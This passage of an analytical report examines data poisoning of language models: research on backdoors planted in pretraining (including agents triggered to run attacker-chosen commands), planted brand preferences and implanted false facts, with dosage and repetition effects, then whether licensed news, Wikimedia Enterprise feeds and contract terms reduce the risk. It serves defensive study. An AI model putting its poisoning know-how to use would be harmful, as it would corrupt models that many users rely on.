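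These examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot target it as precisely. However, the researchers did not put the gibberish models through all the later training that a commercial model receives. So 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, but the backdoor may not remain in a finished product.

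### More complicated backdoors

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished product. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When an agent encountered the trigger, the backdoor made it run a command the attacker had chosen.

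When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents, the backdoor survived every later stage of training. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command in about half of its attempts. It issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other trigger. Ordinary capability tests showed no sign of the backdoor. Much of the poison read like routine technical writing, which made it hard for filters to detect.

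With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes. Hu and colleagues stress that the backdoor persisted at 2,500 documents, where the largest model ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts when given 32 attempts at each. That is a weak effect from a single training run, and a model of the same size trained with 50,000 poisoned documents scored lower, at 0.8 per cent. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8 per cent in the middle-sized model and 0.6 per cent in the smallest, each trained on a smaller corpus. The success rate therefore did not consistently follow either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, and the researchers attribute the odd ordering at low doses to chance. Complicated backdoors may require a fixed number of documents, well above 250, whatever the model's size, but these runs are too few and too noisy to show it.

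The effect of model size is clearer. With the same poison making up 0.1 per cent of the same corpus, success over 32 attempts rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. If this trend continues at larger sizes, frontier models would be more vulnerable, but even the largest model here is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained.

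### Planting a preference

Honest text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the rest of the corpus does not contradict the backdoor, but a planted claim about a well-known company competes with other text about that company. Graf and colleagues tested such claims after estimating how many planted comments reach a corpus. They wrote short texts favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into web text at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of tokens. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted texts did so a little more than half the time.

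At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the poison shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19.0 percentage points. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of good answers to requests), only 2.6 points remained. In the smallest model, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. In the largest model, the shift left after tuning was about the same at all three doses, between 2.3 and 3.3 points. Each score is based on 20 held-out examples for each pair of companies, so differences that small may be due to chance.

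Graf and colleagues report the poison as a share of the training corpus, but the absolute dose can be calculated because each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 65-million-parameter model, for example, was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so 0.01 per cent of its corpus is about 260,000 tokens. The table lists their results before instruction tuning in order of absolute dose, calculated in this way.

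| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Model size | Share of corpus | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 |
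| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 |

At higher doses the shift levels off between 18.7 and 20.7 points. In one pair of runs with similar doses, about 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved a model eleven times its size by 11.1, although the poison's share was ten times lower in the larger model's data. The pair at 520,000 and 600,000 tokens matches less well. The results suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters for preferences too.

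It is only a suggestion, because Graf and colleagues did not design their runs to test it. Model size changes along with the dose, and a larger model may learn more from each text. The match also disappears after instruction tuning, when the shift of 9.5 points falls to 5.5 and the shift of 11.1 falls to 1.5. The researchers also did not measure how much honest text compared the same companies. One token in 100,000 could easily be most of the corpus's text on whether Citroën is better than Renault. If so, poisoned text outweighed honest text on the subject at every dose, and the experiment could not have detected dilution.

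Instruction tuning weakened the preference more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived better in them. These results need not conflict, because the behaviours and the texts differ. Clean fine-tuning trains a model on many balanced answers but may never include a rare trigger.

Testing a model with direct questions can also miss some of the damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models that answered a factual question correctly but still leaned towards the false answer when a decision depended on it. In another test, models trained on misleading posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 no longer gave the posts' inflated count of arrests but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson.

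### False facts

Making a model believe something that contradicts what it has already learned takes more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on invented documents of about 500 tokens each. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models firmly believed fairly plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. For highly implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, adding more documents kept strengthening the belief, but it often gave way when the researchers challenged it.

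These numbers are not directly comparable with 250 documents in a pretraining corpus, because half of the fine-tuning data was about the false fact. Adding more documents also does not always increase belief much. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned 40 false facts at once. Its rate of belief was 8 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500.

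The evidence that attacks on well-documented facts depend on the false documents' share of the text on that subject is therefore indirect. Plausible falsehoods take less text to implant than absurd ones, presumably because the model has read less that contradicts them. But none of these experiments kept the number of false documents fixed while varying the amount of true text on the same subject, which would settle the question.

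*Hubble* (2025) examines exact memorisation in models trained on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, each containing the same number of copies of the same inserted texts. These texts made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger, and models memorised them less well from the larger one. Because dilution reduced memorisation, Souly and colleagues' result does not extend to everything a model can learn from a few documents.

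The effect of false documents also depends on whether their errors are consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on models trained on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59 per cent of its probability on the right answer, though the smallest models did no better than chance. When the wrong answers followed a rule that the model could learn, the right answer's probability in larger models fell from about 5 percentage points above an even split to 7 below. Consistent false claims may therefore need a smaller share of the training data to change a model than unrelated errors would.

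Damage to a model's general quality, the aim of Poison Fountain, has a clearer link to share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length. They found that

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison's share of the training tokens and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. C and a are numbers that they fitted to the results, and both vary with the model's size and how long it trains. A simple theory predicts that a equals 2. At a model's best settings a small push in any direction barely raises its error, so the damage should grow with the square of the push. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare but informative examples that gives an exponent below 2, in which case small doses do more harm than the simple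 theory predicts. On either account, a handful of documents in a web-sized corpus does almost nothing. Within each comparison, though, the share and the count rose together, so the formula does not prove on its own that share is the cause.

The finding that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of dataset size, is well established for simple triggered behaviours, both in pretraining models of up to 13 billion parameters and in fine-tuning. Whether it holds for complicated backdoors is an open question. For attacks on well-documented facts or general quality, a reasonable working assumption is that success depends on the poisoned share of the data, but this has had no comparable test. The choice between many suppliers and few depends mostly on which type of attack a developer fears more.

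### Why prized sources may carry a larger dose

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found that this made little difference to how much the text changed the model. Prized sources are still risky because developers often train on them several times.

GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and less than one through Common Crawl, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained four times on the same 570 billion tokens of selected web text, because their developers had found that repeating good text can work better than a single pass through more text of lower quality. In small trials, Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's graded scheme, with up to seven copies of the best pages, worked better than keeping only the best tenth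 of the pages and training on all of them 5.6 times.

The *K2-V2* (2025) technical report describes a different rule, which uses the number of copies of a web page as a rough sign of its quality. A page with two to five copies gets a weight of 3, one with 101 to 1,000 copies a weight of 8, and one with more than 1,000 a weight of 10. Spammers gain little from copying a page, since a thousand copies increase its weight far less than a thousandfold. But news sites reprint agency stories widely, so a story altered at the agency could get extra weight without the attacker having to copy it.

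If training runs for T tokens and a source of n tokens supplies a fraction h of them, the model trains on the source hT/n times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) makes the same point about mixtures of two sources, where choosing the proportions means choosing how often to repeat the better source.

Suppose that a licensed archive holds 500 billion tokens and a model is trained on 6 trillion. If the archive supplies a fifth of the training text, the model trains on it 2.4 times. If the archive replaces all the scraped text, the model trains on it 12 times. If each repeat counts as much as a new document, an attacker who needs 250 exposures would have to place about 104 documents in the archive in the first case and 21 in the second. A developer would probably shorten the training or find more text before repeating everything 12 times, but replacing scraped text with the archive increases repetition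 and so reduces the number of documents an attacker needs.

It is uncertain whether each repeated reading of a document counts as much as the first. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises research showing that repetition reliably increases memorisation, and that larger models need fewer repeats. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different texts in each run. If those were about as long as the comments in their filtering tests, a dose of 260,000 tokens repeated each one more than a hundred times, and the model still acquired the preference. Slocum and colleagues tested repetition directly by reducing the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to as few as 2,000 while keeping the length of training fixed. This did not weaken belief in the more plausible falsehoods, but it did weaken belief in the least plausible ones, in one case from 80 to 50 per cent.

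Nobody has run the equivalent test for a backdoor planted in pretraining. If Souly and colleagues are right that the effect depends on the number of separate adjustments to the model, repeating a document would work well for an attacker, because repeats are normally spaced far apart in training. But variety also helps. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of a single text could make a model repeat a false claim when asked, while varied documents did much more to make it apply the claim in other tasks.

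The timing of the poison also matters. Developers often add small, valuable sources in midtraining, near the end of training, when less clean text remains to weaken a backdoor. But they also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, poison placed at the end had little effect when the learning rate had fallen that far. Hu and colleagues list midtraining among the things they could not test.

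Repeating a source during training helps an attacker less when the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, because the model also rereads the unpoisoned documents in that source. The false account becomes a larger share of the whole corpus, but not of the source it sits in. If an attacker corrupts one article in an archive that has fifty others on the same event, repeating the archive seven times leaves the ratio at one to fifty.

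## What AI companies buy in the licensing market

A developer can train repeatedly on a licensed archive only if its contract permits training, and many of the newer contracts mainly cover other uses. Rob Kelly, who once ran content licensing at the publisher CMP Media, has logged AI licensing deals since January 2023. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a summary from his newsletter, Media and the Machine, counts 91 deals that companies had announced or reporters had uncovered by June 2026. His list had reached 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

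News and journalism account for 48 of the 91 deals, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12. OpenAI is the buyer in 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Among sellers, the picture library Shutterstock has seven, Wikimedia six and Reddit five.

The list is useful but rough. Kelly's yearly totals (12 deals in 2023, 28 in 2024, fewer in 2025 and a projected 36 in 2026) are hard to reconcile with 91 by June. A more serious problem is that the list contains only public deals. JC Cangilla, who used to make content deals for Meta, told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. That is a guess, but if it is roughly right, there are thousands of unannounced agreements and the public ones are probably a poor sample. A company gains much more goodwill by announcing a contract with a famous newspaper than by announcing a purchase like the database of dog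 barks that one AI company bought from the data provider Troveo.

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled a separate list of 73 public deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. OpenAI again has 24, but only 26 are for news, followed by images (16), academic work (15) and material written by platforms' users (14). The two lists probably cover different dates and define a deal differently, so OpenAI's lead is better established than the share of any type of content.

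Most prices are secret. Jia and colleagues found no published figure for 57 of their 73 deals, and the disclosed payments total $677.3 million. The best-known price is the $250 million over five years that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal. Meta later signed a three-year deal with News Corp for up to $50 million a year, according to a Journal report cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and Kelly's list includes a $100 million deal between Google and The New York Times. Most publishers can expect much less. Press Gazette, a trade publication, cites 2024 reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year for training rights.

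### From training archives to live answers

Kelly separately counts live-access deals, under which an AI service can look up a publisher's current material and usually credits or links to it. He counted 2 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. In September, Kelly told The Media Copilot that training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of deals, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. This comparison may overstate the decline in training deals, because one contract can cover both uses and a deal that includes training may not emphasise it.

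*Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) attributes the slow growth of the market for training licences to American copyright law. Courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, which requires no licence, and few companies want to pay for something that a judge may soon declare free. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Department of Justice has argued that training is fair use but conceded that a model's output may not be if it reconstructs and spreads an original work. A model's answers therefore carry a legal risk even if training turns out to carry none, and current news is most valuable in those answers.

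Live access works by retrieval, the same kind of search that led chatbots to the invented hot-dog ranking. The service searches a store of articles or a publisher's feed and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. One bad article can make an answer wrong as soon as the search finds it, but it affects only questions that lead the search to it. The publisher or the AI company can withdraw the article without retraining a model, though answers already given stay wrong and a stored copy may remain for a while.

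The number of licensing deals overstates how much licensed text goes into training, because a developer could buy live access to newspaper articles and still train entirely on scraped pages.

*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a Brookings commentary by the media scholar Courtney Radsch, objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. It argues that retrieval is useless without a model that has already learned from publishers' text. That is a reasonable argument about what publishers are owed, but a developer still needs different defences for training and retrieval.

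### What the latest deals cover

The Associated Press has sold both kinds of access. Its first agreement with OpenAI, in 2023, ran for two years and let the company train on AP stories. MediaPost reports that a newer one supplies AP's vote counts through the 2028 election season.

Anthropic's deal with AP, signed just before the American midterm elections in November 2026, looks more like the second. Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) relays an Adweek report based on two unnamed people. On election night, Claude answered questions with polling data credited to AP. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), which covers the same report, says the data was election results. Neither account mentions training, and Ehsan points out that the Adweek report does not say the deal included AP's archive. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, and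 AP did not comment on the record. There is no evidence that the contract put any AP text into Claude's training data.

Adweek called this Anthropic's first payment to a digital news publisher for content. Anthropic had already declared in its European summary for Claude Opus 5 that it held commercial licences for training data. Both statements can be true if those licences came from rightsholders other than digital news publishers. Marty Pesis, who runs Troveo, told Kelly he thinks Anthropic has bought content privately.

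The scope of Condé Nast's deal with Meta is unknown. Two people told Davies that Roger Lynch, then the publisher's chief executive, disclosed the multi-year agreement at an internal meeting before he left in early November 2026. Meta's earlier deals offer little guidance. It signed seven in December 2025, with CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and others. Davies writes that they were meant to incorporate the publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which suggests training. But in its announcement at the time, Meta described real-time news and links in its assistant's answers. An executive at People Inc. has called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which could cover either use.

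Yahoo bought a licence to use publishers' content in AI search answers from the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit formerly known as RSL. The collective launched in November 2026 with the backing of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue so that Scout, its AI search engine, can use members' content, according to Guaglione (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective would not disclose the amount. When it divides the money, it takes into account how an AI product uses an article and whether the product credits the publisher. For example, checking a fact may earn less than displaying detailed election results with a credit, according to a statement quoted in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing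 model*. None of these published terms mentions training.

RSL Standard's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Yahoo among the first supporters of the project's technical standard, which lets a website state its terms to crawlers. Yahoo is therefore not quite an outside customer, and its decision to buy is weak evidence of what other AI companies will do.

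The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026 to agree common standards for AI deals. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 new members joined in October, including The New York Times and The Economist. SPUR does not sell licences, and a publisher's membership gives AI companies no right to use its text.

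The Times's contract with Amazon, announced in May 2025, is unusually clear about how Amazon can use the content. Tobitt reports that it covers both training Amazon's models and showing summaries and short excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa.

### Who sells, and through whom

The Brookings commentary divides the market into three tiers. In the top tier, large AI companies negotiate confidential deals directly with well-known publishers, typically the ones most able to sue them. The second tier has more than a dozen intermediaries, including Cloudflare, Microsoft and start-ups such as TollBit, ScalePost and ProRata. Some detect and block crawlers, some run marketplaces where AI companies pay per use, and some work out which sources an answer drew on and share revenue accordingly. Local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English, specialist outlets and individual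 writers make up the third tier and are effectively absent from the market. The research behind the commentary included more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

Writers in the third tier may have no contracts, but crawlers still collect their work. A developer that used only licensed text would lose most of that work.

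Radsch worries about concentration because Google and Microsoft both use publishers' text and control many of the systems for selling it. They or other large companies could also buy the start-ups that now compete with them. The economist Christian Peukert also expects sellers to consolidate, arguing that only the largest publishers and AI companies can afford to negotiate and audit these contracts directly. Kelly, by contrast, concludes from his list of deals that no publisher dominates and that AI companies are spreading their risk, since even Shutterstock has only seven deals and 36 belong to publishers he groups together as "other".

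They disagree partly because they look at different things. Kelly counts contracts, so a small magazine's deal weighs as much as News Corp's, while Radsch and Peukert are concerned with who can get a contract. Neither approach measures how much text each seller supplies or how many AI companies depend on the same seller. The number of companies can be worked out for some publishers, mostly from Press Gazette's list. Digiday adds that AP takes part in Microsoft's content marketplace.

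| Seller | AI companies reported to have a deal with it |
|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon, Meta |
| Financial Times | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google |
| Hearst | OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft |
| People Inc. | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta |
| USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) | Perplexity, Microsoft, Meta |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta |

No seller dominates the market, but several sell to three or four of the biggest buyers. Their deals cover different uses, however. A wrong vote count at AP could appear in the answers of every service that displays AP's results, while a doctored story in AP's archive would enter the training data only of companies licensed to train on that archive.

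Collective licences make the quality of the text harder to judge, because one contract can cover thousands of publishers with very different editing standards. Any website can adopt the RSL technical standard for free, so a site's use of it shows only that the owner has stated terms and doesn't indicate whether the text is sound.

Companies also pay for unlicensed text. Pachal describes brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which scrape the web and resell what they find to AI companies, advertising agencies and investment firms. This market is worth about $1 billion by one estimate, and very little of the money reaches publishers. The data is still scraped, although the buyer has an invoice and can complain to the seller.

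Resale also tends to remove the record of where data came from. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, in which over 70 per cent omitted licence information and more than half of the licences stated contained errors. Only six of the 73 deals they examined mentioned sharing revenue with creators. Reddit had sold $203 million in data licences by early 2024 and paid its volunteer writers nothing. Jia and colleagues argue that creators who receive no continuing payment have no financial reason to maintain the quality of their data or police its misuse.

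Licensing has grown alongside scraping and shows little sign of replacing it. The rate at which AI crawlers bypass websites' voluntary access restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute.

### Contracted data

AI companies also buy a great deal of contracted data from vendors whose workers range from general annotators to doctors and lawyers. The main vendors in 2025 included Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Reuters reported that year that Surge had earned more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale had earned $870 million. Each figure is larger than the $677.3 million total that Jia and colleagues could find for all public licensing deals, some of which run for several years.

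Competing developers hire the same data vendors. Until mid-2025, Scale worked for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Surge's customers have included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mercor has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that other customers were pulling back. Smaller rivals such as Labelbox and Handshake expected to pick up the work.

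These customer lists come mostly from press reports and may be out of date. No public record shows how many developers each vendor serves now, or how much of a particular model's fine-tuning data a vendor's workers wrote. Still, at least two or three leading developers have used each of the big vendors. The vendors' output is used for fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, whereas much of the news that AI companies license is never used for fine-tuning.

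### Why buyers say they pay

Yahoo says it licenses content for its quality. In a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), senior vice-president Eric Feng said, "AI answers are only as good as the sources behind them." A colleague added that the licence gives Scout access to "more trusted content".

Other buyers say less about why they license data, and most of the explanations come from outsiders. The obvious reason to license election data is to get current information. Publishers had been blocking Anthropic's crawler, and IT之家 reports that a lack of current news limited what Claude could say about recent events. A consultant interviewed by Davies suggested that Condé Nast's writing on products and lifestyle could help Meta with shopping features. Kelly thinks OpenAI wants exclusive material, fewer lawsuits and better relations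 with publishers.

Legal risk can cost far more than a licence. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors and book publishers cost it about $1.5 billion, or some $3,000 per work, according to Ehsan. That is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found for public licensing deals. Peukert says that licensing gives established AI companies legal certainty and protects their reputations.

None of these buyers has publicly given poisoning or tampering as a reason for its deal. This is weak evidence about what they think, because companies write announcements for customers, investors and courts, and their security staff may well ask suppliers questions that never appear in a press release. A buyer that chooses edited news because it trusts the source will also avoid some false stories, even if security was not its motive. But editing does not protect an article from someone who later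 alters it in the publisher's database.

The customers that left Scale had something like a security concern. Reuters reported that Meta's rivals feared their research plans would leak to Meta through Scale. The report did not suggest that they were worried about what might be in the data.

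## What a licence changes between the source and the training set

Contracts between publishers and AI companies are mostly confidential, so it is easier to work out what a licence could change than what any particular licence requires. Suppose a regional newspaper's report of a leak at a chemical plant ends up in a model's training data. A crawler may have copied it from the newspaper's website, or the newspaper may have sent it to the developer through a feed, a direct supply of articles under a licence.

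### One article by two routes

The reporter writes the story, an editor checks it, and someone loads it into the publishing system. An outsider could mislead the reporter with a forged document, or break into the system and change the text. A licence prevents neither unless it commits the newspaper to extra checks. If a false sentence remains in the publishing system after these steps, the crawler and the feed both receive it in the same words.

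The licensed and scraped routes diverge when the story goes online. The web page may include comments from readers, while a licensed feed can carry only the headline, text and date. An attacker therefore cannot use a comment section to add text to an article that arrives by such a feed. Leaving out advertisements helps much less, because Graf and colleagues found almost no advertising text in crawled pages.

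A crawler accepts whatever the server at a web address returns. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on lapsed domains, but they also mention ways to alter a page on a live site, such as exploiting a flaw in its software, coercing its owner, or tampering with unencrypted traffic. An encrypted feed prevents tampering in transit, and if it comes from a separate system, it may also be unaffected by an attack on the public website, but it doesn't help if the owner gives in to coercion.

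The developer then cleans the text. A licensed feed can supply the article without the page around it, so menus and captions are less likely to get mixed into the sentences. But a well-written false article would probably pass the usual filters whether it was licensed or scraped. A developer that trusts the newspaper might even exempt its articles from filtering, or train on them several times.

Two days later, the newspaper learns that the plant had released only steam, and corrects the story. A crawler gets the correction if it returns to the page. The Olmo 3 team kept the latest crawl of near-identical pages, so its method would favour the corrected version if Common Crawl had collected it. A feed can deliver the correction the same day. However, other websites may have copied the original story, and the newspaper cannot correct those copies.

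A developer that adds licensed text to scraped text may receive a clean, corrected article through the newspaper's feed and also scrape the old version with its comments. It could easily keep out some of these old versions by excluding the newspaper's domain from its crawl, but copies on other sites would still get in.

Some licences do not provide a feed. Under the RSL standard, for example, a developer could pay for an article and then collect it from the same web page as before. The payment would change the developer's legal position without making the article harder to tamper with.

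### Domains, fixed versions and decoys

Direct delivery removes the risk from expired domains. This helps a developer a lot if it would otherwise download pictures from old links, but only a little if it trains on text already stored in Common Crawl.

A feed can also supply fixed, dated versions of each article. If the newspaper publishes a hash of each version, the developer can check that nobody has changed the text since. Anyone can hash a crawled page, but only the publisher can provide an original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues' defence assumes that the people who compile a dataset are honest and that the first copy was sound. If an intruder alters the story before the newspaper calculates the hash, the altered version will pass the check.

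Site owners who are paid an annual fee should have less reason to serve decoys to crawlers, since doing so would put the fee at risk. A licensed crawler also should not set off traps meant for crawlers that ignore instructions. But payment would probably not sway protesters such as the people behind Poison Fountain, who are not asking for a share of the revenue.

The people who write for a platform may also object to a deal that pays only its owner. In *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, Saltman tells Reddit users to overwrite all their posts with random words, wait a few weeks, and then delete them. Saltman is writing for a company that sells a tool for this. During those weeks, a licensed feed would presumably deliver the random words too, even though Reddit was being paid for it.

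### Wikimedia Enterprise

Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for large users, pay for delivery rather than permission. Wikipedia's open licences already let anyone reuse its text, and the service advertises "no additional contract for data licensing". Monthly snapshots are free, daily ones start at $5 per gigabyte, and a live stream of every change starts at $100,000 a year.

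Wikimedia Enterprise supplies each article with what it calls credibility signals. These include the latest editor's experience and permissions, any restrictions on who may edit the page, and whether volunteers have hidden part of a revision because it contained harmful or private information. In May 2024, according to its *API Changelog*, the service added a "revert risk" score, a model's estimate of the chance that another editor will undo the latest change.

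Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes the other additions from that month. One marks articles about breaking news, which change quickly. Another shows whether Wikipedia is keeping an article out of search engines, as it does with articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed. For English articles, the service also counts tags that editors have added, such as "citation needed" or a warning about bias. A developer could use this information to hold back a new, unreviewed article, or to keep an old version of a page until editors have settled a doubtful edit.

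The public snapshots that Carlini and colleagues examined contain the articles without these scores, so a developer who downloads one cannot easily tell which pages somebody vandalised just before it was taken. But developers can get the scores without paying. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started* confirms that every response includes them, and a free account allows 30 snapshot downloads a month. The guide describes the access as read-only, so someone who stole a customer's login could download articles but not alter them.

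The scores need careful handling. In the service's own sample, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of a table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model gave the edit a 72 per cent chance of being reverted. Wikimedia sets a much higher threshold for acting on such scores itself. According to a specification on Wikimedia Phabricator, its engineers' task tracker, its automatic reverting tool cannot act on any score below 0.95, even if a community chooses a lower setting.

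A developer can set a lower threshold than that. Undoing a good edit wastes a volunteer's work, whereas a developer that wrongly distrusts an edit only trains on a slightly older version of the article. The developer would have to keep previous snapshots to have that version.

The score also applies to a single edit, so an attacker could insert a false claim and then correct a comma, and a snapshot taken after the second edit might show a low score even though the claim was still there. The live stream would show both edits. A customer of the stream could also wait a day before accepting any change, which would apply the delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed without relying on Wikimedia to change its public snapshots.

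The score may sometimes be missing. Engineers treated revert risk as optional when they added it to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, according to the task description in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*. If the scoring service failed, the update would go out without a score, and the engineers aimed for "most articles" to have one. A customer's software should not treat a missing score as a low one.

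Some signals cover only certain languages. Counts of editors' tags began with English Wikipedia, and reference-quality scores, introduced in 2025, began with six European languages. This is unfortunate because Carlini and colleagues found that some other language editions were far more exposed to timed edits than the English one.

Even a perfect prediction of reverts would not show that an article is true. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the signals are not filters or judgements of accuracy. Editors may leave a plausible falsehood in place for years, especially if it has a citation. Wikimedia Enterprise also suggests that developers include Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a bad edit that goes uncaught could influence a model more than an error on an ordinary web page.

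### What sellers promise

Paying customers of Wikimedia Enterprise get a 99 per cent service-level guarantee and a promised response time from support staff. Such guarantees normally cover whether a service is running, and a running feed can still deliver a vandalised article. According to the Wikimedia Enterprise help page *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized*, how long bad revisions last varies widely with the language and its editors. When an editor repairs a page, the live stream sends the new version, but customers who don't use the stream have to request it. The help page also refers customers to the risk indicators, so checking the text is largely up to them.

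Wikimedia's general terms promise even less. They offer its services "as is" and disclaim all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, according to an extract AgnesDeLion posted on a site that reviews terms of service (*The service is provided 'as is'*). A paid contract could replace those terms, but Wikimedia Enterprise advertises reliable delivery and support, not a warranty that the articles are accurate.

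Reddit's published policy mainly restricts what buyers may do. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that licensees may not use deleted posts, pass content to law enforcement or infringe intellectual property. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* lists respect for deletions under the first of the policy's six main points, users' privacy. These rules protect Reddit and its users. A developer worried about poisoning would want Reddit to make promises to the buyer, such as to report that someone had hijacked a group of old accounts.

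Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends contract terms that cover warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability. The advice is for organisations that buy AI systems, but it would suit a developer buying text equally well. It shows what a careful buyer can ask for, but gives little evidence of what publishers have agreed to.

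The deadline for reporting incidents is probably the most valuable of these for a developer. If a newspaper discovers an intruder on Monday and warns the developer on Tuesday, the developer can leave the affected articles out of a training run that starts on Friday. Laws on reporting breaches mostly concern personal data, so a publisher whose articles had been altered might have no duty to tell its customers unless the contract required it.

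Audit rights would let the developer examine who can change the archive and whether the publisher logs those changes. A warranty of accuracy is harder to get, because no newspaper can guarantee that every story is true. A publisher could more reasonably promise that the text it delivers matches what its editors approved.

Damages are a poor remedy in any case. Commercial contracts often cap liability at the fees paid over some period, and a local newspaper could not pay to retrain a large model even without a cap. The developer would also have to show that the supplier's text caused the fault, which would be difficult if the same false claim also appeared on a hundred scraped pages in the training set.

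### Recall before and after training

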